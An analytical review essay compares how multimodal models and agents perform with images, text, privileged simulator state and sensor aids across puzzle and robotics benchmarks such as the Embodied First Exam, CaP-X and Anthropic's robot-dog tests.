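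Pictures can work as a format for these puzzles. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) trained a vision model from scratch on ARC puzzles as images, then trained it further on each new puzzle. It solved 60.4% of the original benchmark, close to the human average. The same type of model averaged only 17.6% on the new puzzles of Mondorf and colleagues. The result on the original benchmark still suggests that o3 and similar models score very low on images because of how they process them, not because the pictures lack information.

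### Tasks with many steps

In all of these tests the model answers once, so it has no chance to recover from a misreading. In *VisGym*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 17 tasks that take several moves and rewrote four of them in text characters: a maze, a sliding-block puzzle, a patch-fitting puzzle and a matchstick equation. They tested four models on both versions.

GPT-5 did better with text in most of these tasks, and its success rate was often three to four times as high. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one task, got worse on another and barely changed on the other two. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.5V, did poorly with both text and pictures. In the matchstick task all four models did much better with the picture, probably because the text version built large digits out of small characters and distorted their shapes. The researchers conclude that GPT-5's main weakness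 is reading the image rather than planning many moves. That explanation fits GPT-5's results but not Gemini's.

In VisGym's picture condition, the model also gets text feedback after each move on whether the move was legal. When the researchers removed this feedback from four tasks, every model's average success fell, so the models had not been reliably inferring the effects of their moves from the pictures alone.

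The four rewritten tasks show the whole puzzle at once, and nothing changes until the model acts. The comparison therefore barely tests whether an agent looks in the right place, remembers what has gone out of view or reacts in time. VisGym also includes a 3D maze and robot-arm tasks in which part of the scene may be hidden, but it has no text versions of them.

Meng and colleagues used the removable captions in Gym-V, their suite of 179 tasks, to study how what an agent observes affects its learning. In four tasks, they compared training on images alone with training on images plus captions. The difference was largest in a task about finding the longest path, where the agent with only images made little progress and the agent with captions soon came close to the maximum reward. Across their experiments, captions and written rules mattered more than the choice of training algorithm. Because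 the captions were added to the images, the comparison does not show how text alone differs from images alone. Captions can also pick out the relevant facts, which may explain part of the benefit.

### Does practice improve perception or attention?

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve an agent that works from images, but a higher score does not show that the agent sees better. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on four tasks, including Sokoban and a grid game about avoiding holes in ice. In Sokoban its success rate rose from 13% to 80%. Its accuracy on simple questions about single images, such as how many boxes or holes they contained, rose by no more than about 11 points.

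To find where the improvement came from, the researchers trained small classifiers (probes) to read the answers from the model's internal activity. If a probe succeeds, the information is present at that point in the model. Probes on the vision encoder, which processes the image first, did no better after the model was trained than before. In the ice game, their accuracy stayed between 66% and 69%. Probes on a middle layer of the language model improved from 81% to 92%. The language model's attention also shifted slightly from the text toward the image.

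The researchers then directly increased the untrained model's attention to the image. Its accuracy on the ice-game questions rose from 28.9% to 33.9%, with gains of one to three points in the other tasks. This supports the idea that attention is one cause, though a modest one. The probes tested only a few simple facts, so the encoder may have changed in ways they didn't detect. The researchers also leave open how much of the success over many moves comes from better answers about single images. In Sokoban, most of the 67-point improvement probably came from learning what to do.

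### Newer models

The gap between text and picture scores did not narrow across the model generations that SEAM covers. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 17 points on text and 15 on pictures, which widened the gap slightly, from 15 points to 17. Among Anthropic's models, the gap grew from about 11 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 26 for Claude Sonnet 4, because the text score rose while the picture score fell slightly.

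None of these paired tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. *AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, some of them recent, on 1,000 questions about images and videos from web pages, robots, games and similar settings. GPT-4o scored 31.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 55.0% and the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, 58.5%. Extended reasoning accounted for 17 points of GPT-5.6 Sol's score, whereas more reasoning effort alone had not helped o3 with ConceptARC images. The remaining errors came mainly from misreading the screen or scene, and seldom from faulty logic. Newer models are therefore better at using images, even on a test that excluded easy questions. But *AgentVQA* has no text version, and text scores may have risen just as fast, as they did between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

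## Robots with and without the simulator's exact state

In a puzzle test, a researcher can change the form of the input and leave almost everything else the same. This is harder with simulated robots, because a robot given exact object positions usually gets other help too, such as unlimited resets. The Embodied First Exam, which Wang and colleagues published in November 2026, reports scores with full access to the simulator and with sensors only, and its controlled runs measure how much of the difference comes from exact positions.

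### How the exam works

The exam has 1,156 tasks for 47 simulated robots, including single arms, humanoids, four-legged robots and drones. Wang and colleagues adapted 745 of the tasks from 26 existing benchmarks, including BEHAVIOR (household chores), and built the other 411. Their own tasks include untying a knot, assembling IKEA furniture, catching a thrown ball, painting a calligraphy character and playing badminton, and one suite tests safety. The harnesses include Codex and Claude Code. An agent can steer the robot one movement at a time, write a program that steers it, or train a controller.

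The published scores cover a core set of 456 hard tasks. All of them have a Standard test, 391 also have a Privileged test, and 54 have a Realtime test. The versions of a task share a starting scene, success rule and time limit. Time limits range from 30 minutes to four hours.

In the Privileged Setting, the agent has full access to its own copy of the simulator and can practice there before submitting a recording of the robot's movements or, for some tasks, a control program. Separate software replays the recording from the original starting scene and checks whether the robot succeeded. Moving an object directly in the simulator's memory doesn't help the agent, because the recording contains only the robot's actions.

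In the Standard Setting, the agent works through the robot's sensors, and the software grades what happens live. Nine suites allow between 3 and 50 resets and count only the last try. The others allow no resets. In most suites, the software signals success to the agent. The Realtime Setting is the same, except that the simulation doesn't wait for the agent.

In one BEHAVIOR task, a two-armed robot has to carry three sheets of plywood from the garden into a corridor. With full access, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote separate scripts for grasping, opening the door and carrying, and tested each one in its copy of the simulator, where it could reset after a fall. Its recording passed after 72 minutes. With only sensor input, the same agent picked up two sheets, then drove the robot backwards and sideways in a single command without checking the camera. The robot hit a kerb and tipped over.

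The table gives the percentage of tests that each agent solved.

| Agent | Standard (456 tests) | Privileged (391 tests) | Realtime (54 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6 | 77.5 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.0 | 59.3 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.1 | 42.7 | 9.3 |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 10.1 | 37.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 23.8 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 3.7 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.1 | 16.9 | 1.9 |
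| GLM 5.3 Flash | 2.4 | 9.7 | 0.0 |

On the 391 tasks that have both a Privileged and a Standard test, GPT-6 Astra solves 77% with full access and 30% through sensors. It solves 191 tasks only with full access and four only through sensors.

### Separating exact state from resets

To test whether poor perception caused that 47-point drop, Wang and colleagues started from the Standard interface and added two features of the Privileged Setting. One was a query that returns the position, orientation, size and speed of every object. The other was unlimited resets, with commands to save the scene at any moment and return to it later. GPT-6 Astra attempted the tasks with neither feature, with each one alone and with both.

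| | Usual reset limits | Unlimited resets and saved scenes | Effect of resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors only | 28% | 53% | +25 points |
| Sensors and exact object state | 45% | 68% | +23 points |
| Effect of exact state | +17 points | +15 points | |

The baseline here is 28% rather than 30% because these runs used the default version of each task, which is the Realtime version for 50 of the 391 tasks.

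Exact state adds 17 points under the usual reset limits and 15 when resets are unlimited. Unlimited resets add 25 points without exact state and 23 with it. The two estimates of each effect are close enough to average, which gives about 16 points for state and 24 for resets. GPT-6 Astra solves 77% of these tasks in the Privileged Setting, 49 points above the baseline. Exact object state accounts for about a third of that gap and unlimited resets for about half. Crediting the whole gap to state would overstate its effect about threefold.

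Resets helped mainly by letting the agent practise the hard part of a task. Only 14% of the successes in the run with resets came in the first episode. Another 66% came in an episode that began from a saved scene, where the agent could retry a difficult grasp without repeating the earlier steps. A robot in a real kitchen cannot restore an earlier scene after a mistake.

On the 50 Realtime tests, resets mattered even more. The agent solved 30% at baseline, 38% with exact state, 64% with resets and 80% with both. Exact state therefore added 8 points alone and 16 points alongside resets, a difference of only four tests.

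That leaves about nine points of the gap unexplained. Some of that probably comes from abilities that neither addition provides, such as advancing the physics one step at a time or calling ready-made planning routines. Full access also lets the agent read the simulator's software. In one painting task, GPT-6 Astra studied the code that determines how the brush leaves ink, wrote its own copy, used it to plan three strokes and submitted its answer after four minutes. In a soccer match between humanoid robots, all five winning Privileged attempts reused the opposing team's walking controller, which came with the simulator. Such code is also privileged information that a list of object positions does not contain. The added query was also narrower because Wang and colleagues removed goal markers, objects due to appear later in a task and labels that identify hazards.

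### Precise and coarse stages

To find where in a task relying on sensors hurts performance most, Wang and colleagues had coding agents split 427 of the core tasks into stages, such as opening a fridge or putting a tomato inside, and label the stage at which each failed attempt went wrong. They classed a stage as precise if it needs a tight fit, an exact pose or path, or contact with a moving object, and as coarse if the robot only has to reach a region, fill a container, grasp something or work a mechanism such as a door.

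With full access, the eight agents had a failure rate of 22% at both precise and coarse stages. Through sensors, the rate was 56% at precise stages and 38% at coarse ones. It rose from 34% to 80% for assembling parts, but only from 23% to 35% for placing an object. Some of the difference between precise and coarse stages arises because different attempts reach different stages. When the same agent reached the same stage of a task in both settings, the failure rate was 25 percentage points higher through sensors at precise stages and 15 points higher at coarse ones.

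One stage of a task was fitting the front guard onto a fan, which works only if the guard is within 5 degrees of the fan's axis. Claude Opus 5.5 did this when it had access to the simulator's exact state. With only sensor input, it held the guard 36 to 39 degrees off the axis, and pushing moved the whole fan. In another task, a humanoid had to head a ball ten times in a row. Four agents did so with access to the exact state, but with only sensor input they managed five, four, two and one.

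In the controlled runs, exact coordinates did not help most on the tasks that required the most precision. The table covers the tests that GPT-6 Astra failed at baseline and shows the percentage solved in each later run. The only change in the first row was that the software no longer notified the agent of success, so this row roughly indicates how often a second attempt succeeds by luck.

| Change to the baseline | 91 failures at precise stages | 97 failures at coarse stages |
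|---|---|---|
| Success signal hidden | 19 | 14 |
| Exact object state added | 21 | 34 |
| Resets added | 36 | 44 |
| Both added | 47 | 67 |
| Full Privileged access | 73 | 60 |

Exact state adds 20 points at coarse stages without resets and 23 with them. At precise stages, it adds 2 points without resets and 11 with them. This is likely because an agent can know exactly where a peg and a hole are without knowing how the peg will shift in the gripper when it touches the rim. With resets, the agent can find out by trying, then use the exact positions to see how far it missed. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the differences at precise stages amount to only two tests without resets and ten with them.

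The labels are not enough to determine how much of the loss comes from perception. The labelling agents named perception as a cause in only 4% of failures in the Standard Setting, but they worked from video and logs, where a wrong position estimate often looks the same as a badly executed movement. For nearly half of the failures they analysed, they could record nothing more specific than a control problem.

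Agents also tended to get stuck at the same stage in both settings. For each task, Wang and colleagues compared where agents most often failed with full access and where they most often failed using sensors, excluding tasks where this was the first stage in both settings. The stages matched in 57% of the remaining tasks, compared with 9% expected by chance. This suggests that full access mostly makes the same hard steps easier rather than creating a different task.

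### Access changes how models compare

Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon are about one point apart in the Standard Setting and 17 points apart in the Privileged Setting. The Standard figures cover 65 more tests, most of them from the safety suite, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change in the gap. A buyer choosing a model for a robot with cameras would see a clear winner only in the Privileged figures.

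Yet much of the 17-point gap may come from Gemini's content filter rather than from how well the two models use exact state. The filter cut off 108 of Argon's failed Privileged attempts, compared with 36 in the Standard Setting. Without those 108, Argon solved 167 of 283 Privileged tests, or 59%, the same as Claude. That figure is too high if the filter cut off difficult attempts more often than easy ones.

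The Privileged Setting also requires the agent to submit its answer, so an agent can fail by submitting nothing. Qwen3.8 Max solved three more Standard tests than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but 29 fewer Privileged ones. Qwen submitted nothing in 94 of its Privileged attempts, compared with 4 for DeepSeek.

The models' successes also overlap more when they have full access. With it, GPT-6 Astra, the best model, solved 92% of the tests that Claude Opus 5.5 solved and 95% of those that Argon solved. In the Standard Setting, where the models rely on sensors, it solved 59% and 66%. The other models therefore succeed through sensors on many tasks that GPT-6 Astra fails, although the privileged scores suggest it can do nearly everything they can. Some of this difference is luck, since each agent had one attempt per test.

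The choice of harness can matter almost as much as having the simulator's exact state. GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the Standard tests in Codex and 22% in Claude Code. In Codex, Argon solved 29% and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 26%.

Comparisons between different teams are even less informative. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* lists a success rate on held-out tasks of 12.4% for the top team in the standard track and 5.2% for the top team in the privileged track. The standard track's rate is more likely higher because the stronger teams entered it than because privileged information made robots worse.

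Relying on single attempts weakens all the exam's results, though it affects the averages less. Hiding the success signal, which was the closest thing to repeating the baseline, changed GPT-6 Astra's score by only three points. Task selection is also a concern, because Wang and colleagues left out of the core set tasks that they judged easy and tasks that a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, had solved. This lowers all the agents' scores and may particularly disadvantage GPT-6 Astra, which belongs to the same family as GPT-6 Luna.

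The controlled runs that separate the effect of exact state from the effect of resets used only GPT-6 Astra, and the relative size of the two effects could differ for weaker agents. When relying on sensors, the five weaker agents failed without making the necessary contact in 9% to 19% of the stages that required it, compared with 3% to 4% for the three strongest, so exact positions might help the weaker agents more.

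All the scores also come from simulation. In a separate demonstration, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each guided a metal loop along a bent wire with a real robot arm, trying not to touch the wire. GPT-6 Astra got further in all eight trials, but a single game cannot show how well the simulated scores predict performance on real robots.

### Exact positions, perception software and descriptions

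*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had already tested smaller steps between exact state and sensor input in March. Twelve language models wrote Python programs to control simulated robot arms in seven tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to the other. Each model had 100 trials per task at each of several tiers. It wrote a single program in tiers S1 to S4 and could revise its program over several turns in M1 to M4.

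| Tier | Source of object positions | Commands available | Feedback between turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | The simulator's exact state | High-level | None |
| S2 | Perception software using colour and depth images | High-level | None |
| S3 | As S2 | Low-level, with examples | None |
| S4 | As S2 | Low-level, no examples | None |
| M1 | As S2 | High-level | Program output and error messages |
| M2 | As S2 | High-level | As M1, plus a camera image |
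| M3 | As S2 | High-level | As M1, plus a written description of the scene and its changes |
| M4 | As S2 | Low-level, with examples | As M3 |

S1 gives the program the objects' exact positions and their exact outlines in the image. Fu and colleagues included it to separate planning from errors in perception. Average success rose at every step from S4 to S1.

In S2, the language model's program calls separate software to find the "red cube" in the image, and the model does not look at the scene itself. The drop from S1 to S2 therefore reflects the software's errors and how well the program handles them. It reveals little about the language model's own ability to interpret images. The software's errors can be basic. In LIBERO-PRO scenes, a request for the alphabet soup often produced the outline of the tomato sauce.

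The tiers with several turns come closer to testing the model's own use of images. Letting models read their program's output and error messages (M1) generally raised success. Adding a camera image after each turn (M2) lowered it, while adding a written description of the scene and what had changed (M3) raised it above both M1 and M2. Fu and colleagues suspect that models struggle to use an image to correct a program because they have rarely trained on code together with images of physical tasks.

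That may be right, but the descriptions did more than turn an image into words. Gemini 3 Pro was given the task, and its descriptions picked out the relevant details, compared the scene before and after, and judged whether the robot had finished. In one trial on a real arm, the robot had to put a blue cube on top of a yellow one. The yellow cube was on top of the blue one, with a green cube above both. The description stated this and listed the order in which the robot would probably have to move the cubes, so the coding model received part of the plan as well. Weaker coding models also gained the use of a stronger model's vision. A test of the format alone would have to restrict the descriptions to what each image shows.

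Successful agents in M1 often made their own symbolic record. Their programs printed the estimated positions of objects and then checked, for example, whether one cube was now higher than another.

Finding objects also takes skills that a test with exact positions doesn't require. Fu and colleagues built CaP-Agent0, an agent that combines written descriptions, a library of reusable functions and several drafts of each program. In a BEHAVIOR task, it picked up a radio in 56% of 25 trials, compared with 24% for a model that wrote one program and 36% for a program written by a person. A robot that drove too close to the radio often lost sight of it, and CaP-Agent0 did better largely because it moved the robot to get another view.

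### Training with exact state

A robot trained with exact state does not necessarily depend on it later. Fu and colleagues trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on three tasks using the exact state of tier S1. With noisy perception, a correct program sometimes fails because the software got a position wrong, so training would have penalised the model for good code. They then tested the trained model in 100 trials per task with the noisy perception of S2 and in 25 on a real arm. The table gives success rates as percentages.

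| Programs written by | Simulation: lift cube / stack cubes / wipe spill | Real arm: lift cube / stack cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 25 / 4 / 30 | 24 / 12 |
| Model after training | 80 / 44 / 93 | 84 / 76 |
| Human experts | 93 / 73 / 100 | 92 / 84 |

In one example from before training, the model's stacking program moved the gripper above the green cube and opened it without having picked up the red cube. After training, the program picked up the red cube first and used the sizes of both cubes to calculate how high to place it. The program calls the same function to get a cube's position whether the position comes from the simulator or a camera, so the same code works with either, and the improvements don't depend on perfect coordinates.

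This is good evidence that a model can learn the order of steps from exact state and then use it on a real robot, at least in short tasks where other software handles perception. We can't conclude anything from it about models that have to interpret the images themselves. The table also has no S1 scores for comparison, so it doesn't show how much less successful the trained model was without exact state.

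### A test without privileged state

In September, *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) took away the perception software as well. Its 25 tasks for a two-armed robot provide colour images from head and wrist cameras, the cameras' calibration, and the robot's joint and contact readings. The agent gets no exact object positions, no depth and no software that finds objects or suggests grasps. To locate a bottle, it has to choose points in the images, and a geometry tool calculates a position from them without checking whether they are the right points. The software never tells the agent whether it has succeeded, so the agent must decide when to stop.

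Lyu and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each task. Success rates ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%. GPT-6 Astra in Codex had the highest rate and solved 22 of the 25 tasks at least once. Claude Opus 5 came next with 49.3%. Agents had trouble aligning objects, keeping hold of them and judging whether they had finished. In some failed attempts, the robot completed the movements the agent ordered, but the objects did not end up where the task required.

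GPT-6 Astra's 73% on CodeActionBench is more than twice its score in the exam's Standard Setting, although that setting also provides depth. The difference probably comes from the tasks, since the exam's core set leaves out the easier ones. The two scores are therefore not directly comparable, even though both tests rely on sensors. CodeActionBench has no version with exact state, so it doesn't measure how much its agents lose by working from images. Still, the strongest agent can solve most of its manipulation tasks without privileged information.

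Lyu and colleagues criticize the earlier CaP-X tiers for changing several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. This criticism is fair for the step from S2 to S3, which makes the commands more basic and also adds examples of their use. It is less fair for the step from S1 to S2, which changes only the source of the object information. Lyu and colleagues also mention VLCP, a system that receives exact object positions from the simulator and still fails at some grasps and placements.

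## Robots given one missing piece of information

A researcher can test whether an agent lacks a particular fact, such as the direction the robot is facing, by supplying only that fact and leaving the agent to get everything else from its camera. If the score rises sharply, the agent needed that fact and could not reliably work it out. Giving the agent the position of every object shows how much it gains from all those facts together, without showing which ones it lacked.

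A score that doesn't change is harder to interpret. Suppose a robot fails whenever it misjudges either its heading or the distance to a door, and it misjudges both in every run. Supplying only the heading or only the distance won't change its score, although the robot needs both.

### Finding a point in an unfamiliar building

In point-goal navigation, a simulated robot starts without a map in an unfamiliar building and has to reach a point such as "8 metres ahead, 3 metres to the left". Much of the research uses Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces.

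In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on this task for 2.5 billion steps. The agent could move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 cm of the target. It had a depth camera and a simulated "GPS+Compass" sensor that gave its exact position and heading relative to the start. It failed about one episode in 1,000 and came within 3% of the performance of a planner that knew the shortest path.

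The position sensor makes the task much easier than it sounds. Let g be the target's position as seen from the robot. If the robot moves by t and then turns by an angle θ, the target's new position is

g′ = R(−θ)(g − t)

where R(−θ) rotates a vector by −θ. With exact readings, this update is correct at every step. The agent always knows where the target is and only has to find a way around the walls.

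A robot without the sensor has to estimate t and θ, and its errors add up. Covering 10 metres takes 40 forward steps. If the robot overestimates each step by 5 mm, or 2%, it stops 20 cm short, which is the limit for success. A constant heading error of just over one degree would put it 20 cm to one side.

Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) reported in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* that agents' success rate fell from 99.6% to 0.3% under more realistic conditions. But those conditions removed the position sensor, which the agents had trained with, and also added noise to the camera and the robot's movements, so the missing sensor may not explain the whole drop.

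Agents designed to work without the sensor did far better. Zhao and colleagues used visual odometry, which estimates a robot's motion by comparing successive camera images, to raise the best success rate on the realistic benchmark from 64.5% to 71.7%. *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020) had already used learned odometry to take second place in the 2020 Habitat Challenge. Because its motion estimator was separate from the part that chose where to go, the researchers could adapt the agent to noisy movements without repeating the compute-intensive navigation training.

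*Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) then separated the causes of the loss. An agent with a sensor giving its exact position and heading succeeded in 99.8% of episodes, even though its camera and movements were still noisy, so the missing position explained nearly all of the loss. Improving the odometry raised success without the sensor from 64% to 96%. Half of that gain came from increasing the odometry's training data from 500,000 pairs of images to 5 million.

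### A compass for a robot dog

Language models have a similar weakness. In *Claude plays robotics*, a July report from Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had models steer a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The model set the robot's walking and turning speeds, and a pretrained controller moved the legs. The model periodically received a picture from a forward-facing camera. The 11 tasks included finding a table marked with a blue X, getting through a maze, and returning to the start from memory after all the markers had vanished. Each model had 100 trials under each condition, or about nine per task.

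The most useful aid was a compass, a line of text that gave the robot's heading in degrees alongside each picture. It raised the score of every configuration tested. A green crosshair in the centre of the picture and a coloured depth overlay made little difference, though the overlay slightly lowered the stronger models' scores.

The researchers also tried replacing the forward view with one from behind and above the robot. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 3.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100, but raised Opus 4.7's by 5.8 and Mythos Preview's by 10.7. Mythos Preview was the strongest model in these tasks. The new view helped most in tasks where the model had to keep track of its own position, and usually hurt in tasks that depended on the forward view.

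Berman and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty is keeping track of where the robot is. The compass result supports this, since an error in heading also causes errors in every later estimate of position. But the evidence is less complete than in point-goal navigation, because none of the aids gave the robot's exact position. It is unclear whether the models would have gained much more from that or whether the remaining failures had other causes.

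The compass is also a realistic aid. Real robots often carry sensors that measure heading, though less exactly than a simulator does, so a test that includes a compass may predict their performance better than one without it. The view from behind is less realistic, because most robots don't have a camera following them.

Extra reasoning mostly did not make up for the missing information. Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 whether it had no reasoning, a 20,000-token reasoning budget or the maximum reasoning setting. The exception was Mythos Preview, whose scores differed by nearly 14 points between its worst and best settings.

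In one of the 11 tasks, the model had an overhead map of an L-shaped hallway instead of a camera, and it had to write the whole sequence of commands before the robot moved. Models generally struggled without practice, so knowing the layout was not enough. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, but on a longer course neither it nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even after 20 practice runs. The robot sent back no information as it walked, so it is unclear whether the plans were bad or the models misjudged how far each command would move the robot.

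### A cursor for a robot arm

Berman and colleagues ran a second set of tests on a simulated robot arm in LIBERO, a benchmark of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Each model moved the gripper directly, using camera images and force readings but no object coordinates. The best model, Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5% of attempts across 40 tasks.

On ten of these tasks, the researchers added a cursor, shown as a small red X, to the image from the gripper's camera. The model could move the X to get the identity and distance of the object at that point. Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% (3 of 50 trials) to 32% (16 of 50), which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The other models also improved a lot. Depth maps and segmentation overlays with object labels had almost no effect.

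These overlays give the same kinds of information as the cursor's answers, distances and the identities of objects, and they cover the whole picture. So the cursor probably helped more because of the form of its answers. It gave the model a name and a number for a point the model had chosen, while with the overlays the model had to find the relevant patch and interpret the colours. However, the setting that adds the cursor also turns on the gripper camera, and if the model didn't otherwise have that close-up view, the view may explain some of the gain.

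A real robot would need a depth sensor and object-recognition software to provide such a cursor. The software would sometimes misidentify objects, as it did with the soup and tomato sauce in CaP-X, so 32% is probably optimistic for a real arm with the same model. Even with exact information from the simulator, Mythos Preview failed about two-thirds of the time.

### Depth and touch with a newer model

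GPT-6 Astra is much better at controlling a robot arm from images. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested it with different amounts of depth information on four difficult tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a variant of the same benchmark. Each row of the table covers 40 trials.

| Added to the colour images | Success | Average number of commands |
|---|---|---|
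| Nothing | 47.5% | 34.6 |
| Camera calibration | 60.0% | 26.3 |
| Calibration, with an instruction to estimate depth first | 62.5% | 28.9 |
| Exact depth map | 67.5% | 24.2 |
| Tool that returns the exact 3D position of any chosen point | 60.0% | 27.0 |

Camera calibration describes how a camera projects the scene and where it is mounted. It contains no information about the objects, yet providing it seems to have produced more than half the gain that the exact depth map did. With calibration, the model could estimate depth fairly well by itself, with average errors of 2 to 4 cm in three example tasks.

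The order of the rows is less certain than it looks from the percentages. The exact depth map led to eight more successes than images alone, and only three more than the point tool. By contrast, Berman and colleagues found that depth maps helped little and querying points helped a lot. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because their cursor also named the object, and it helped models that hardly ever succeeded without it.

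A larger test found almost no benefit from depth. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), an agent built on GPT-6 Astra attempted 2,100 episodes of RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. Adding the simulator's depth raised its success rate from 51.6% to 52.4%, a difference of about 17 episodes that could easily be chance. The largest gain was in precision tasks, from 37.3% to 41.0%. The simulator's depth is cleaner than a real sensor's. The depth tool in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) adds simulated noise, so it is a better guide to what a robot would gain from a depth camera.

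Touch information made a bigger difference, and its form mattered at least as much as having it. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on five tasks, such as putting a bottle on a shelf, with 100 trials per condition across the tasks. It succeeded in 14% of trials with camera images alone and 30% when it also received pictures of the readings from touch sensors. When text gave the measured forces along three axes instead of the touch pictures, success rose to 50%. Adding the pictures back to the text gave 48%. The text leaves out how pressure varies across the sensor, so the model did better with less detail. It has probably seen few pictures of touch readings in training, but it can directly use a number for the force on a gripper.

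### Another model's description in place of the picture

Berman and colleagues also replaced the camera images with descriptions written by Gemini 3.1, the best of the models they tried at answering questions about images. They reasoned that a model that already uses images well should do worse with descriptions, because words leave out some of what a picture shows. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, and Gemini's score fell further.

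As in CaP-X, the older models may have benefited from a stronger model's visual ability as well as from the change of format. Gemini's result is a better test of the format alone because the same model processed the scene in both conditions. Its lower score with text suggests that useful detail was lost when the image was converted to words. The descriptions that outperformed images in CaP-X went beyond reporting what was in view.

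The decline among newer models also affects how to read older comparisons. Replacing images with text in a 2024 test may have removed a serious handicap, but doing so now may remove useful information.

### When the missing information costs time

PARTNR, a benchmark Meta released in 2024, has two simulated robots work together on household tasks. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (Li, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on this benchmark, giving them a text list of rooms and furniture. In one condition, the list also gave the location of every object. In the other, it left out objects the robots had not yet found. Neither condition used a camera, so the comparison measures only the value of the extra information.

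| Model | Tasks completed, objects listed / hidden | Average simulation steps, objects listed / hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one copy controlling both robots | 82% / 85% | 1,144 / 2,036 |
| GPT-4o, a separate copy for each robot | 88% / 86% | 1,831 / 5,375 |
| o3-mini, one copy controlling both robots | 89% / 86% | 2,347 / 2,815 |
| o3-mini, a separate copy for each robot | 89% / 92% | 1,952 / 4,977 |

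Hiding the objects hardly changed how many tasks these models completed, but it slowed them down. Tasks took at least two and a half times as long when each robot had its own copy of the model. PARTNR sets no time limit, so completion rates alone don't show this slowdown. A much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, completed 46% of tasks with the objects hidden, down from 56%, when one copy controlled both robots.

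The benchmark also makes searching easy. A single "explore" command makes a robot visit all the furniture in a room, and the software then adds whatever is there to the list. Some tasks name the place to look, as in "move the sushi mat from the kitchen counter". A robot with a camera could look straight at the counter and still fail to recognise the mat.

Even with text input, every model had trouble judging where its robot was. In one run, a model found the sushi mat and tried to pick it up from too far away. The software returned an error saying the robot was not close enough, and the model then sent the robot to the counter. Such messages supplied the missing fact after the mistake and probably kept many runs from failing. A real robot gets much less specific feedback when its gripper closes on empty air.

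### Trials on a physical robot

Berman and colleagues also had models steer a real Go2 around an office. They ran too few trials for reliable success rates, but the failures resemble those in simulation. In one task, the robot started about 25 feet from an overturned table with a blue X on it, facing the other way. Many models stopped the robot more than a metre short. Some older ones steered it past the table while reporting that it was getting closer. Grok 4.1 Fast sent the robot towards the table's reflection in a glass door, and the researchers had to stop it.

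No model completed a loop of the office corridors using vision alone. Some walked past the opening where they had to turn. Others mistakenly treated the turn into the next corridor as complete, then turned again and went the wrong way. A heading reading would immediately reveal the second kind of mistake, but the only aids shown in the published examples with the physical robot are the crosshair and the depth overlay.

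The crosshair and the depth overlay both had mixed effects. Opus 4.6 used the crosshair to notice that the robot was drifting off course in a hallway, and corrected it. In another run, it saw a small trash can to the left of the crosshair and concluded that the way was clear. The crosshair marks where the camera points but doesn't show how wide the robot is, and the can was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. With the depth overlay, which a computer-vision model estimated, Opus 4.6 often discussed the colours sensibly, but at a corridor turn it steered towards some plants and a water cooler instead of the open space.

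### Testing a model without the rest of the robot

Because small additions made such a difference, Berman and colleagues argue that testing a language model in isolation will understate what it can do inside a robot system. A company building a robot will normally give the model a working controller as well as sensors.

The evidence comes partly from tests with MolmoAct, a pretrained model that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. On the 40 LIBERO tasks, MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every language model did much better this way than when it controlled the arm directly, but worse than MolmoAct alone, so these scores are mostly due to MolmoAct. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overrode good proposals too often.

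Three new tasks support the argument better. MolmoAct could not complete any of them by itself. With Mythos Preview supervising, it solved a substantial share, and it also scored above zero when Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 supervised it. Mythos Preview probably could not have solved the tasks alone either, since it had rarely completed a LIBERO task by direct control. The result is based on 36 trials per model.

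Berman and colleagues write that a model's influence on the physical world can change "by orders of magnitude" with the information it has. The cursor's effect was smaller, about fivefold, but still enough to change the conclusion of a safety assessment, so it makes sense to test a model with the aids its robot will have. Assessors would underestimate a robot with good object recognition if they left out the cursor, and overestimate a robot with poor recognition if they included it.

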